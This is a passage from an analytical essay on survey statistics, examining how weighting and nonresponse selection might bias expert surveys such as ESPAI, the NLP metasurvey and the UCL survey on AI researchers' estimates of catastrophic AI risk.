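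To prevent this, survey teams often trim the largest weights, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) follows the usual procedure in its survey of the public. It starts with weights based on each panel member's probability of recruitment, adjusts them to match known figures for the US population, and trims them at about the 1st and 99th percentiles.

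The margin of error for Pew's 5,410 respondents is 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample of that size, so the weighted answers are about as precise as 3,750 equally weighted ones. Part of that loss of precision was deliberate, because Pew invited extra people from some small groups and then weighted their answers back down.

### Which surveys of AI researchers used weights

Pew did not weight the other half of the same study, a survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. It explains that there is "no definitive source of population benchmarks" for AI experts, so the results represent only the people who responded. In Pew's *Q&A* about the study, researcher Brian Kennedy says Pew can't be certain the sample properly represents every part of the field without such benchmarks.

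This is a good reason not to claim that the results describe all AI experts, but Pew could still have weighted the answers to match the people it invited. It had built its own list of 8,377 authors and presenters from 21 conferences, and had affiliations for many of them. Weighting to that list would have corrected for some of the nonresponse, even if the list was incomplete. Gender would have been a natural trait to include, since Kennedy notes that male and female experts sometimes disagreed.

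Weights would not have corrected every bias, though. After a trial mailing brought in very few responses, Pew rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more, which could have attracted people particularly interested in it from every group.

The NLP Community Metasurvey is also unweighted. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) don't say why in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, but they compare their respondents with the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). People in the United States made up 58% of respondents and 35% of members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. The members are only a rough stand-in for the survey's target group, which was authors with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

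Weighting could have turned a narrow majority into a minority here. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could in some sense understand language. Agreement was 61% among those in the United States, which implies about 37% elsewhere. Reducing the American share to 35% lowers the overall figure to about 46%. This shift is ten times as large as in the industry example because both the imbalance (23 points) and the difference in opinion (24 points) are much larger. The weighting would also cut the effective sample size from 327 to about 270, with a margin of error of 6 points, so neither figure is clearly different from half.

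Weighting would probably have changed the metasurvey's result on catastrophe less. In that question, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war this century. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between respondents' traits and their answers. The correlation between living in the United States and agreeing with this statement isn't on the list, so it is at most about 0.19 in either direction. Matching the ACL's American share would therefore move the 36% by roughly 4 points at most. Women were more likely to agree (46%), but their share of respondents was already close to the ACL's.

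They suspect that Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey, was a larger source of bias. Weighting couldn't correct for this because nobody knew how many of the 6,323 people in the target group used Twitter.

Grace and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI results without weighting by group and don't give a reason. AI Impacts instead argues from the separate group comparisons that any bias is small. That is probably right for the traits it measured, but a weighted estimate would show the size of their combined effect.

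*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data published by AI Impacts, doesn't fill this gap. It covers only the questions about timing. More people had answered the question about machines doing all tasks than the one about automating all occupations, so Adamczewski resampled the answers to give the two questions equal weight. The resampling doesn't adjust for the kinds of people who responded.

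His preferred method, which also takes the median forecast instead of the mean, gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. The original analysis gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Correcting the share of responders who studied in Asia would move the 2047 forecast by less than a year, so the choice of question and averaging method affects the timelines far more than the mix of responders does.

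None of these surveys has a published weighted result to compare with the unweighted one. The largest effect of weighting on a catastrophe estimate is the drop of about 6 points in Müller and Bostrom's overall mean. The groups measured in ESPAI differ much less than the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

### Variables for future surveys

The best traits for weighting predict both whether someone responds and what they think, and the organisers must be able to find those traits for nonresponders. The last column describes the 2023 ESPAI responders.

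| Variable | Source for nonresponders | Link with opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venue | Invitation list | Weak |
| Employer | Email address or personal page | Weak |
| Region of undergraduate study | CV or LinkedIn | Clear |
| Gender | Guess from public information | Women expected fewer extreme outcomes |
| Years in current field | Earliest papers in the field | Possible |
| Research topic | Titles and abstracts | Not reported |
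| Answers to an earlier wave | Organisers' records | Not reported |
| Prior interest in AI risk | No direct source | Clear |

The organisers could easily weight by venue, because they know it for everyone they invited. This would change little, since authors from the two original conferences and the four new venues differed by only about three months in when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Weighting by research topic looks more promising. Everyone invited has a recent paper, and software could sort the abstracts by whether they concern safety, language models or something unrelated.

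With this many options, an analyst could try different sets of weights and keep the one with the most convenient result. Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 analysis by publishing the plan in advance, and a future plan could also name the weighting variables. The organisers could also publish the invitation list's totals for each trait. Anyone could then rake the public data without learning who had been invited, as long as the anonymised file includes the same traits.

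Prior interest in AI risk would be the most useful variable for weighting, but it is the hardest to observe for nonresponders. About 41% of ESPAI's responders said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the true share among everyone invited were 25%, these responders would get a weight of 0.61 and the other responders 1.27. If it were 41%, every responder's weight would be 1. The survey can't be used to tell which share is closer to the truth, because only responders reported their interest.

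Public records such as AI safety papers and open letters would probably identify only a minority of these people. The organisers could follow up with nonresponders and ask how much they have thought about the subject. That is easier to answer than a question about the probability of extinction, but people who have thought a lot about the subject may again be the most likely to reply.

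## Testing how much selection would change the results

Nobody knows what the nonresponders think, but it is possible to calculate how much they would have to differ from the responders for a finding to no longer hold. In this section, "concerned" researchers are those who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, unless otherwise stated.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 40% of the responders are concerned. Concerned responders are then 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 40%). The true share of invited people who are concerned could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonresponders are concerned, to 91% (6% + 85%), if all of them are.

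The economist Charles Manski set out the reasoning behind such bounds in 1989. They are valid because they assume nothing about why people responded, but they are nearly useless here. Their width equals the nonresponse rate, and inviting more people doesn't shrink it. The bounds are even wider for the true median, which could be anything from 0% to 100% because more than half of the people invited didn't respond.

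*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) calculates the margin of error for a *New York Times* poll of 1,532 voters that had a 1.4% response rate. By the usual method, the estimate of Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote is 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumptions about nonresponders, the estimate is 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting can't narrow this second margin, because the nonresponders in every group could still hold any opinion.

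Only an assumption about the nonresponders can narrow the range of possible results. If their share of concerned people is within 10 points of the responders' share, the true figure for ESPAI is between 31.5% and 48.5%. Sampling error barely widens that range, but the range now depends mostly on the assumption. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among nonresponders, their estimate for him fell to 49.5%, and his lead disappeared.

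### The selection ratio

It is often easier to judge how much more likely concerned people are to respond than to guess what nonresponders think. Let π be the true share of concerned people, and suppose they are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, who respond at a rate p. Concerned responders are then πkp of the people invited, and other responders are (1 − π)p. The concerned share of responders, s, is therefore:

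s = πk / (πk + 1 − π)

The rate p cancels out. Solving for π gives:

π = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Selection multiplies the odds of being concerned by k, so the formula divides the responders' odds by k to recover the odds among everyone invited. The table applies the formula to a survey with a 15% overall response rate in which 40% of responders are concerned.

| Selection ratio k | True share concerned | Response rate, concerned | Response rate, others |
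|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1.5 | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |

The worst-case bounds are the extremes of the same formula. The true share could be 6% only if every concerned researcher responded, which would make k about 10. It could be 91% only if every unconcerned researcher responded, which would make k about 1/15.

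The ratio compares the average response rates of two groups, so it can be close to 1 even if individuals' chances of responding differ greatly, for example because some were on holiday. Estimating a range for the mean requires a stronger assumption that limits how much those individual chances differ. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, build on a method by Peter Aronow and Donald Lee that lets each person's chance of selection vary freely between two limits. The ten answers used earlier to compare medians and means (0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80%) average 14.6%. If nobody is more than twice as likely to respond as anybody else, the true mean could be anywhere from about 10% to 21%.

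Miratrix and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming that opinions in the population follow a symmetric or otherwise regular curve. That assumption would be hard to defend for ESPAI, where answers bunch at round numbers and a few are very high.

### Christiano's estimate

In January 2024 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this reasoning to defend ESPAI in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). He wrote that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, their true share would be about 20% instead of 40% (the formula gives 18%). He considered a ratio of 3 implausibly large and said that even 2 would surprise him. He guessed around 1.5 in either direction, so that the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%".

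One reason he gave was that the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for views on risk to have a huge effect on who took it. Another was that the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were ratios of about 1.5. He also thought that a ratio of 2 would imply "a very serious piranha problem".

Statisticians use the term "piranha problem" for the fact that many large, independent influences can't all act on the same outcome. If views on AI risk doubled a person's chance of responding, dozens of other opinions and traits should have effects as large, and together they would explain more than all of the variation in who responds.

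The argument is weak mathematically. If concerned researchers respond at twice the rate of others (k = 2) and the overall response rate is 15%, the correlation between being concerned and responding is only about 0.15. That explains roughly 2% of the variation in who responds, so more than 40 unrelated traits could each have an effect of that size. The argument is more persuasive as a rule of thumb, because few traits double response rates, and none of the five that Grace and colleagues compared did so.

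### Whether demographic gaps set a ceiling

The demographic gaps are a little larger than Christiano's figure. If a quarter of nonresponders work in industry, everyone else was 1.7 times as likely to respond as industry workers. With a k of 1.7, the true share of concerned researchers would be 28%.

More importantly, the organisers compared those traits because they could look them up, not because the traits had much to do with the survey's subject. The gap on an opinion the survey asks about could be larger than the largest gap among the five traits. That largest gap is still a useful starting point for a guess, which is how Christiano used it.

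A better approach is to consider how selection would work, which is most likely through interest. People who find the future of AI interesting are more likely to open the email, and some of them are also concerned. The response ratio for concern then depends on how closely interest and concern are related. The table assumes that 30% of the people invited are interested. Its response ratios come from the experiment by Groves, Presser and Dipko and from the much higher estimate by Boyle and colleagues, which relies on what people said they would do.

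| Interested people's response rate, compared with others' | k if 50% of interested people and 30% of others are concerned | k if 70% and 20% are concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as high | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 4.5 times as high | 1.35 | 2.1 |

Even very strong selection by interest produces a modest k if interest and concern are only loosely connected. This supports Christiano's intuition better than the demographic gaps do. For k to reach 2, selection must be strong and interest must be closely connected to concern.

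A comparison using the people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 provides a rough check. Within its margin of error, the correlation between pessimism and responding could be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.13. If 40% of these people count as concerned, k would be between roughly 0.7 and 1.7. This range applies only to people who had already responded once.

A k of about 1.5 is therefore sensible for a pessimistic but realistic test. A k of 2 looks unlikely but possible.

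### The break-even for the median

The median for everyone invited is at least 5% only if at least half of them would answer 5% or more. Setting π to one half in the formula gives the largest ratio at which that holds:

k = s / (1 − s)

Here s is the share of responders who answered 5% or more. On the question about long-run outcomes it was 57.8%, so the break-even ratio is 0.578 / 0.422, or about 1.4. Sampling error alone means it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.5. At Christiano's ratio of 1.5, only 48% of the people invited would answer 5% or more, and the median would be slightly below 5%.

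For the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues say only that "a majority" answered 5% or more. AI Impacts adds in its defence of the survey that the 45th percentile of the three versions combined is still 5%, so at least 55% of respondents must have answered 5% or more. The last column of the table is a guess, which assumes that 20% of respondents answered at least 5% but less than 10%, as they did on the long-run question.

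| Question | Share answering at least 5% | Break-even k | Break-even k, guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 57.8% | 1.4 | – |
| Extinction, future AI advances | 50% or more | 1.0 or more | 2.0 |
| Extinction, inability to control AI | 51% or more | 1.0 or more | 2.4 |
| Extinction, within 100 years | 50% or more | 1.0 or more | 1.6 |
| The three extinction versions combined | 55% or more | 1.2 or more | 2.0 |

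If the guess is right, changing the extinction medians would take considerably stronger selection than changing the "extremely bad" median. Counting the answers in the public data would check the guess in minutes, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for working with that data. By contrast, a k of just 1.05 would bring the median for inability to control AI below its current 10%, because only 51% of responders answered 10% or more.

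Here k compares the response rate of people who would answer 5% or more with that of people who would answer less, so it can differ from k at the 10% threshold. Suppose half of the people invited would answer below 5%, 20% between 5% and 10%, and 30% at 10% or above. If the most worried group responds at twice the rate of everyone else, k is 2 at the 10% threshold but 1.6 at the 5% threshold. If instead the people below 5% respond at half the rate of everyone else, k is 2 at the 5% threshold and about 1.6 at the 10% threshold. A low response rate among dismissive researchers would therefore distort the median more than a high response rate among very worried ones.

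Rounding makes the median even more fragile. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, guessed that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". AI Impacts replies to a similar objection that someone with a tiny probability in mind would naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a good answer for people who mean one in a million, but a weaker one for people who mean 2% or 3%. If 4% of responders rounded up to 5%, the break-even for the long-run question would fall from 1.4 to less than 1.2.

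### Which claims survive

The same method works for any claim of the form "at least a share t of researchers are concerned". The break-even is the odds among responders divided by the odds in the claim:

k = [s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)]

AI Impacts announced the 2023 results by saying "a third to a half of participants" gave at least a 10% chance. This is true of the participants however much selection there was. The table shows how much selection there could be before the corresponding claims about everyone invited would be false.

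| Question | At least a third concerned | At least a fifth | At least a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome (38% of responders) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Extinction, future AI advances (47%) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Extinction, inability to control AI (51%) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Extinction, within 100 years (41%) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

On the long-run question, the claim that the share is "a third or more" is no safer than the median, since a k of 1.2 is enough to make it false. On the question about future AI advances, the claim still holds at Christiano's k of 1.5. "A substantial minority", taken as a fifth, holds at a k of 2 on every question. The share would fall below a tenth only if k were at least 5.5, far more than the evidence suggests.

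Grace and colleagues call the similar answers across questions, surveys and groups "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. The consistency shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. It is weaker evidence that selection didn't bias the result, because each wave's respondents chose to take part before answering any of its questions, and the same kind of selection could recur in every wave.

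Whether the claim about most researchers holds depends on what "nontrivial" means. If it means 5%, the claim fails at a k of 1.4 on the long-run question. If it means anything above zero, the break-even k is at least 1.8. In 2023, 64% of responders gave non-zero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at least that many didn't rule out the bad ones.

### People who refuse because they are unconcerned

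AI Impacts put the share of nonresponders who decline because of their opinions at roughly 10%. If all of them are unconcerned and the other 90% resemble the responders, 40% of whom are concerned, then 36% of nonresponders are concerned. The share among everyone invited is then 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 36, or 36.6%. This corresponds to a k of about 1.15, so AI Impacts is right that the effect would be small.

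The calculation also helps to make larger ratios concrete:

| Nonresponders who refuse because they are unconcerned | True share concerned | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.6% | 1.15 |
| 17% | 34% | 1.3 |
| 27% | 31% | 1.5 |
| 44% | 25% | 2 |

A k of 2 requires only that 12% of unconcerned people and 24% of concerned people respond. Most people in both groups could ignore the email for ordinary reasons, so a k of 2 doesn't require 44% of nonresponders, or about 6,900 people, to have deliberately stayed away because they were unconcerned, which would be hard to believe. The informal poll behind the 10% figure doesn't rule out a k of 2 either, because its confidence interval of 2% to 48% corresponds to a k between 1.03 and a little over 2.

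Small biases can also add up. Suppose the 10.3% of responders with a particular interest in the subject make up only 3% of the people who would consider taking part, and all of them gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. Correcting for this lowers the share of answers at 5% or more from 57.8% to 54.4%. Adding refusers equal to 10% of nonresponders, all of whom would have answered below 5%, lowers it further to 49.7%. Neither bias would move the median alone, but together they bring it just below 5%. AI Impacts considers the two biases only separately.

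### Pattern-mixture models

The selection ratio belongs to a family of methods called selection models, which describe how the chance of responding depends on opinion. A pattern-mixture model instead describes the opinions of responders and nonresponders separately, then combines them in proportion to their numbers. The simplest version is the basic bias formula with an assumed difference between the two groups. Both approaches describe the same situations in different terms. For example, a k of 1.5 means that 29% of nonresponders are concerned, and a k of 2 means that 22% are. Pattern-mixture models are easier to use for means. If nonresponders' mean probability of extinction from future AI advances were half the responders' mean of 16.2%, the mean for everyone would be about 9%.

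A more elaborate version, the proxy pattern-mixture model by Rebecca Andridge and Roderick Little, uses the traits known for everyone. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias* (2023) applies it to the two large surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination. Analysts use the responders' answers to combine traits such as age and education into a single score, the proxy, that predicts opinion. They then compare the responders' average score with the population's. If the score predicts opinion well, a small gap in the score suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that the gap in opinion is also small.

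Analysts don't know whether people select themselves by the traits in the score or by the opinion itself, so they vary a parameter between these two extremes. In the basic model for means, they multiply the gap in the score by the score's correlation with opinion at one extreme and divide it by that correlation at the other. If the correlation is 0.8, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations in the score implies a bias of 0.08 to 0.125. If the correlation is 0.1, the same gap implies a bias of 0.01 to 1.

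ESPAI is much closer to the second case, because citations and employer hardly predict views on extinction. The model would produce a very wide range, which accurately reflects how little can be inferred from those traits. Its parameter is also hard to interpret, though *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) rewrites the model in terms of who responds to make sensitivity analysis easier. For a survey with such weak proxies, a table of selection ratios is simpler and nearly as informative.

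### Reporting a sensitivity table

A sensitivity table shows what a result would be under different amounts of selection. For the 2023 wave it could look like this:

| Result | k = 1/1.5 | k = 1 (as reported) | k = 1.25 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, at least 5% | 67% | 58% | 52% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, at least 10% | 48% | 38% | 33% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
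| Extinction, future AI advances, at least 10% | 57% | 47% | 42% | 37% | 31% | 23% |
| Extinction, inability to control AI, at least 10% | 61% | 51% | 45% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Extinction, within 100 years, at least 10% | 51% | 41% | 36% | 32% | 26% | 19% |

The table should include ratios below 1, because unconcerned people may have been more likely to respond. Organisers should also choose the range of k, and say which part of it they find plausible, before they see the answers. Otherwise they could end the range just short of the ratio at which their headline claim stops holding. They can print the break-even ratio next to each claim, so that readers who disagree about the plausible range can draw their own conclusions.

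### What would narrow the ratio

The most direct way to estimate k is to invite earlier responders again. If the organisers sent 1,000 invitations and received 300 replies, as in the earlier example, and 400 of the 1,000 people invited were concerned, they could estimate k to within about 20%. This would be enough to distinguish a k of 1 from a k of 1.5, but the estimate would apply only to people who have responded before.

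A small random sample with a high response rate would reach some of the people who didn't respond to the main survey. If 60% of the sample responded and 40% of the respondents were concerned, at least 24% of the whole sample would be concerned, even if none of the nonresponders were. Ignoring sampling error, k in the main survey could then be no higher than about 2.1. This limit doesn't depend on any assumption about the people who still didn't respond.

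Follow-ups with nonresponders can also narrow the plausible range of k. So can randomising payments or invitations, because the randomised groups start out alike and should give similar answers if selection is weak. In the hypothetical follow-up described earlier, which lowered the share from 38% to 29.5%, the implied k would be about 1.5. The 2023 payment experiment was too small to narrow the range.

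## Judging whether the surveys overstate or understate concern

Most public criticism of ESPAI is that it exaggerates how worried AI researchers are, though there are a few arguments that it understates their concern. Most of the surveys that seem to contradict ESPAI asked about something else.

### The critics in Scientific American

Several researchers criticised the 2023 wave in the 2024 Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging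 Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

Of the three, only Dietterich clearly stayed away because of his views, and refusals like his make the surveys overstate the field's concern. Van Erven regrets responding, but his answers are still in the data. If people like him skip the next wave, the average responder will be more worried even if nobody has changed their mind. Mitchell's reason applies to anyone who gets too much email, whatever they think of AI risk. She suspects that it skews the sample toward junior people, and the comparison with nonresponders supports her, but seniority was too weakly related to opinion in 2023 to change the results much.

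Mitchell also objected that the organisers did not invite authors from FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. This objection is about coverage, and the effect is probably small. Suppose these conferences would have added 1,000 people to the 18,459 with working addresses, and none of them would have given an "extremely bad" outcome even a 5% chance. If responders were otherwise typical, the share of everyone invited who would give it at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to 55%.

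Dietterich pointed out that some of the survey questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run outcomes does require this, but the extinction questions don't, so someone who thinks such machines are impossible can answer 0% to them. The extinction questions had medians of 5% and 10%, so the assumption can't explain the 5%.

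Van Erven complained that the organisers asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One version of the question does name a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and respondents gave higher estimates for it than for the version without one. But that cause is still very general, and a detailed scenario might have drawn lower estimates.

Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This justifies the question, but it doesn't address the worry that asking about extinction makes people think it is a serious possibility. Such an effect would raise respondents' estimates of the risk even if everyone invited had responded, so the checks for nonresponse bias wouldn't detect it.

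### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

The longest public argument about nonresponse took place in the comments under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results. A user called lilly, who has also run surveys, argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk and so may never have opened the survey. Lilly thought bias was especially likely because the subject is loaded, and complained that the paper did not mention the response rate until about page 20.

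Grace asked where the critic's view of researchers came from and why that source was less biased than the survey. The view came from two computer science professors. One of them, who was sympathetic to worries about AI risk, had said that the previous survey's results didn't match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. Paul Christiano replied that his own impression of academic opinion was broadly consistent with the survey.

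Impressions like these include people who would never answer the survey, which is an advantage. But friends and colleagues are also a small, selected group. Suppose a professor knows the views of 20 colleagues, and four of them put the risk at 10% or more. Even if the 20 were a random sample of the field, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, which includes ESPAI's 38% for an "extremely bad" outcome. People may also be less willing to admit an unusual worry to colleagues than on an anonymous form.

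The critic volunteered that, as a member of the effective altruism community, they would be biased towards believing the results. This disclosure makes the criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the subject, but provides no evidence about nonresponders.

Christiano thought a bigger problem than selection was that typical machine-learning researchers have not thought seriously about the long-run effects of AI. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but argues that they are still useful because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried. The answers can test that assumption without being accurate forecasts, as long as they are the researchers' real opinions.

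### Funders and affiliations

Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. Some researchers suspected these ties had influenced how the organisers framed the extinction questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt said people in AI were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the industry and its regulation.

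AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little incentive to please anyone. This argument is weak, because organisers who already agree with their funders don't need an incentive. AI Impacts also argues that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, to reduce nonresponse bias. Spending about $100,000 to recruit less interested people would be strange if the organisers wanted a sample full of worried people.

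Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs about AI risk vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the case that AI poses an extinction risk. She conceded that if the criticism is just that the organisers are effective altruists, it is "probably hard to head off".

The funding biases who answers only if people know about it, for example if a researcher who dislikes effective altruism recognises the organisers and deletes the email. Some researchers surely do this, but there is little sign that many recognise the organisers. Anyone can check the analysis of the 2023 data, because the organisers published their plan in advance and released anonymised answers. The organisers' views could influence the results most through the choice of questions, and public data can't show how people would have answered questions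 they weren't asked.

The same objection applies to the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI safety research for prioritising speculative risks over more immediate ones, and they report that few researchers name existential risk as their main worry. So each team got a result that suits its outlook. A team's affiliation is a good reason to read its questions closely, but it doesn't show whether the results are biased or by how much.

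Other teams' results can help a little. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and two colleagues. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and 21% were simply positive. ESPAI found the same mixture of hope and worry. But Bao's survey had a response rate of only 8% and covered social impacts in general, so it can't confirm the figures on extinction.

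### Reasons the surveys might understate concern

The best-supported reason to think the surveys understate concern is that people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia answered less often and gave extinction a higher probability, but the effect is small. About 46% of all responders gave at least a 10% chance on whichever extinction question they got. Suppose the share was 55% among people who had studied in Asia and 41% among everyone else. Raising the Asian-educated share of the sample from 39% to 46%, to match their share of the people invited, would increase the overall figure by about one percentage point.

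The little evidence there is on refusals suggests that ESPAI overstates concern. In 2024, two people told the organisers that they had refused because of the survey's likely consequences, and both worried that the results would help those who advocate a slowdown. Refusals could also hide concern, if people who want AI development to slow down stayed away because they distrust surveys about its progress, but there is no known case of this in ESPAI.

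A third possibility is that the surveys miss staff at the companies building the most advanced AI, and that these people are more worried than other researchers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him.

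This testimony comes from a company whose founders were unusually concerned about AI risk from the start, so it may not describe staff elsewhere. The surveys don't support a general difference between industry and academia. In ESPAI the two groups had the same median, and in the UCL survey people in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. But most people in industry don't work at a frontier company, and neither survey reports separate figures for those who do.

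Even if frontier staff are much more worried, their low response rate can't have had much effect on the results. If they were 5% of the people ESPAI invited and answered at 65% of the overall rate, as industry workers in general did, they would be 3.25% of respondents. If 70% of them and 40% of everyone else were concerned, the survey would understate concern by about half a percentage point.

People who never received an invitation could make a larger difference. ESPAI reaches only published authors, and frontier companies employ many engineers and researchers who don't publish. If there were 5,000 such people and 70% of them were concerned, adding them to the 18,459 would raise the overall share from 40% to about 46%. The 5,000 and 70% figures are invented, and whether these staff belong in the total depends on who counts as an AI researcher.

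### Whether optimists are over-represented

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, warns that expert surveys may contain too many optimists about the field, but gives no figures to support this. The warning comes in a discussion of when advanced AI will arrive, and people who believe in the technology probably expect it sooner.

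The warning could refer to who enters the field or to who answers the survey. People who think AI is promising are more likely to go into AI research, as Joshua Blake pointed out on the forum. This doesn't bias a survey of AI researchers, because their optimism is part of what the survey is supposed to measure, but it is a reason not to treat their forecasts as neutral evidence about AI. Optimists may also be more likely than their colleagues to answer, which would be nonresponse bias.

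It isn't clear whether a survey with too many people who believe in AI's potential would overstate or understate concern about catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, 68% of the 2023 participants thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of those people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, researchers who considered human-level AI inevitable were keener than others to develop AI as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1%). Someone who thinks AI will never have much effect has no reason to be either hopeful or afraid, so a survey with too few of these skeptics could overstate both hope and concern.

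### The UCL survey and its 3%

Critics of ESPAI can most easily cite the UCL survey, because it is larger and seems to show the opposite. For that survey, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people in 2024, chosen at random from about 165,000 people with papers on a preprint server. They sent two reminders and paid nobody. The response rate was 7.6% or about 4%, depending on which responses count.

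One of the questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories, with up to three categories per answer:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety in general | 1.6% |
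| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3% covers only the "existential risk" category, or about 126 people. ESPAI's extinction questions also cover severe disempowerment, and many people who worry about losing control of AI presumably have something similar in mind. The last five rows add up to 12%, although the true share is somewhat lower if some answers fell into more than one of them. But an answer such as "AGI" in the "advanced AI" row may not be about catastrophe.

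In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The data don't support that conclusion, because they show only that existential risk is rarely the greatest worry. Karanam also acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete and that more people worried about control or alignment.

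ESPAI's results show how both findings can be true of the same people. Half of the 2023 respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many of these people would presumably have named misinformation if asked for their single greatest worry, even though their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

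Respondents' overall views of AI are also compatible across the two surveys. In the UCL survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater. ESPAI's respondents were mostly hopeful as well.

The two samples differ. About 5% of the UCL respondents said their jobs involved AI only slightly or not at all, and the survey was available only in English. Because respondents were not paid, interest in the subject probably had more influence on who took part, and the UCL team assumes some self-selection. The survey's focus on responsibility and public attitudes may have attracted researchers who care about present-day harms.

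But selection can't account for much of the gap. If people whose main worry is existential risk had been only half as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%, still far below the 38–51% of ESPAI respondents who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The results differ because UCL respondents were asked for a ranking, while ESPAI respondents were asked for a probability.

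### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an earlier challenge in 2016, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He distrusted the survey by Müller and Bostrom, partly because Bostrom's book gave no response rates for it, so he had the AAAI send a single question to its 193 fellows, senior researchers chosen for their achievements. Eighty answered (41%).

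The question was when we will achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

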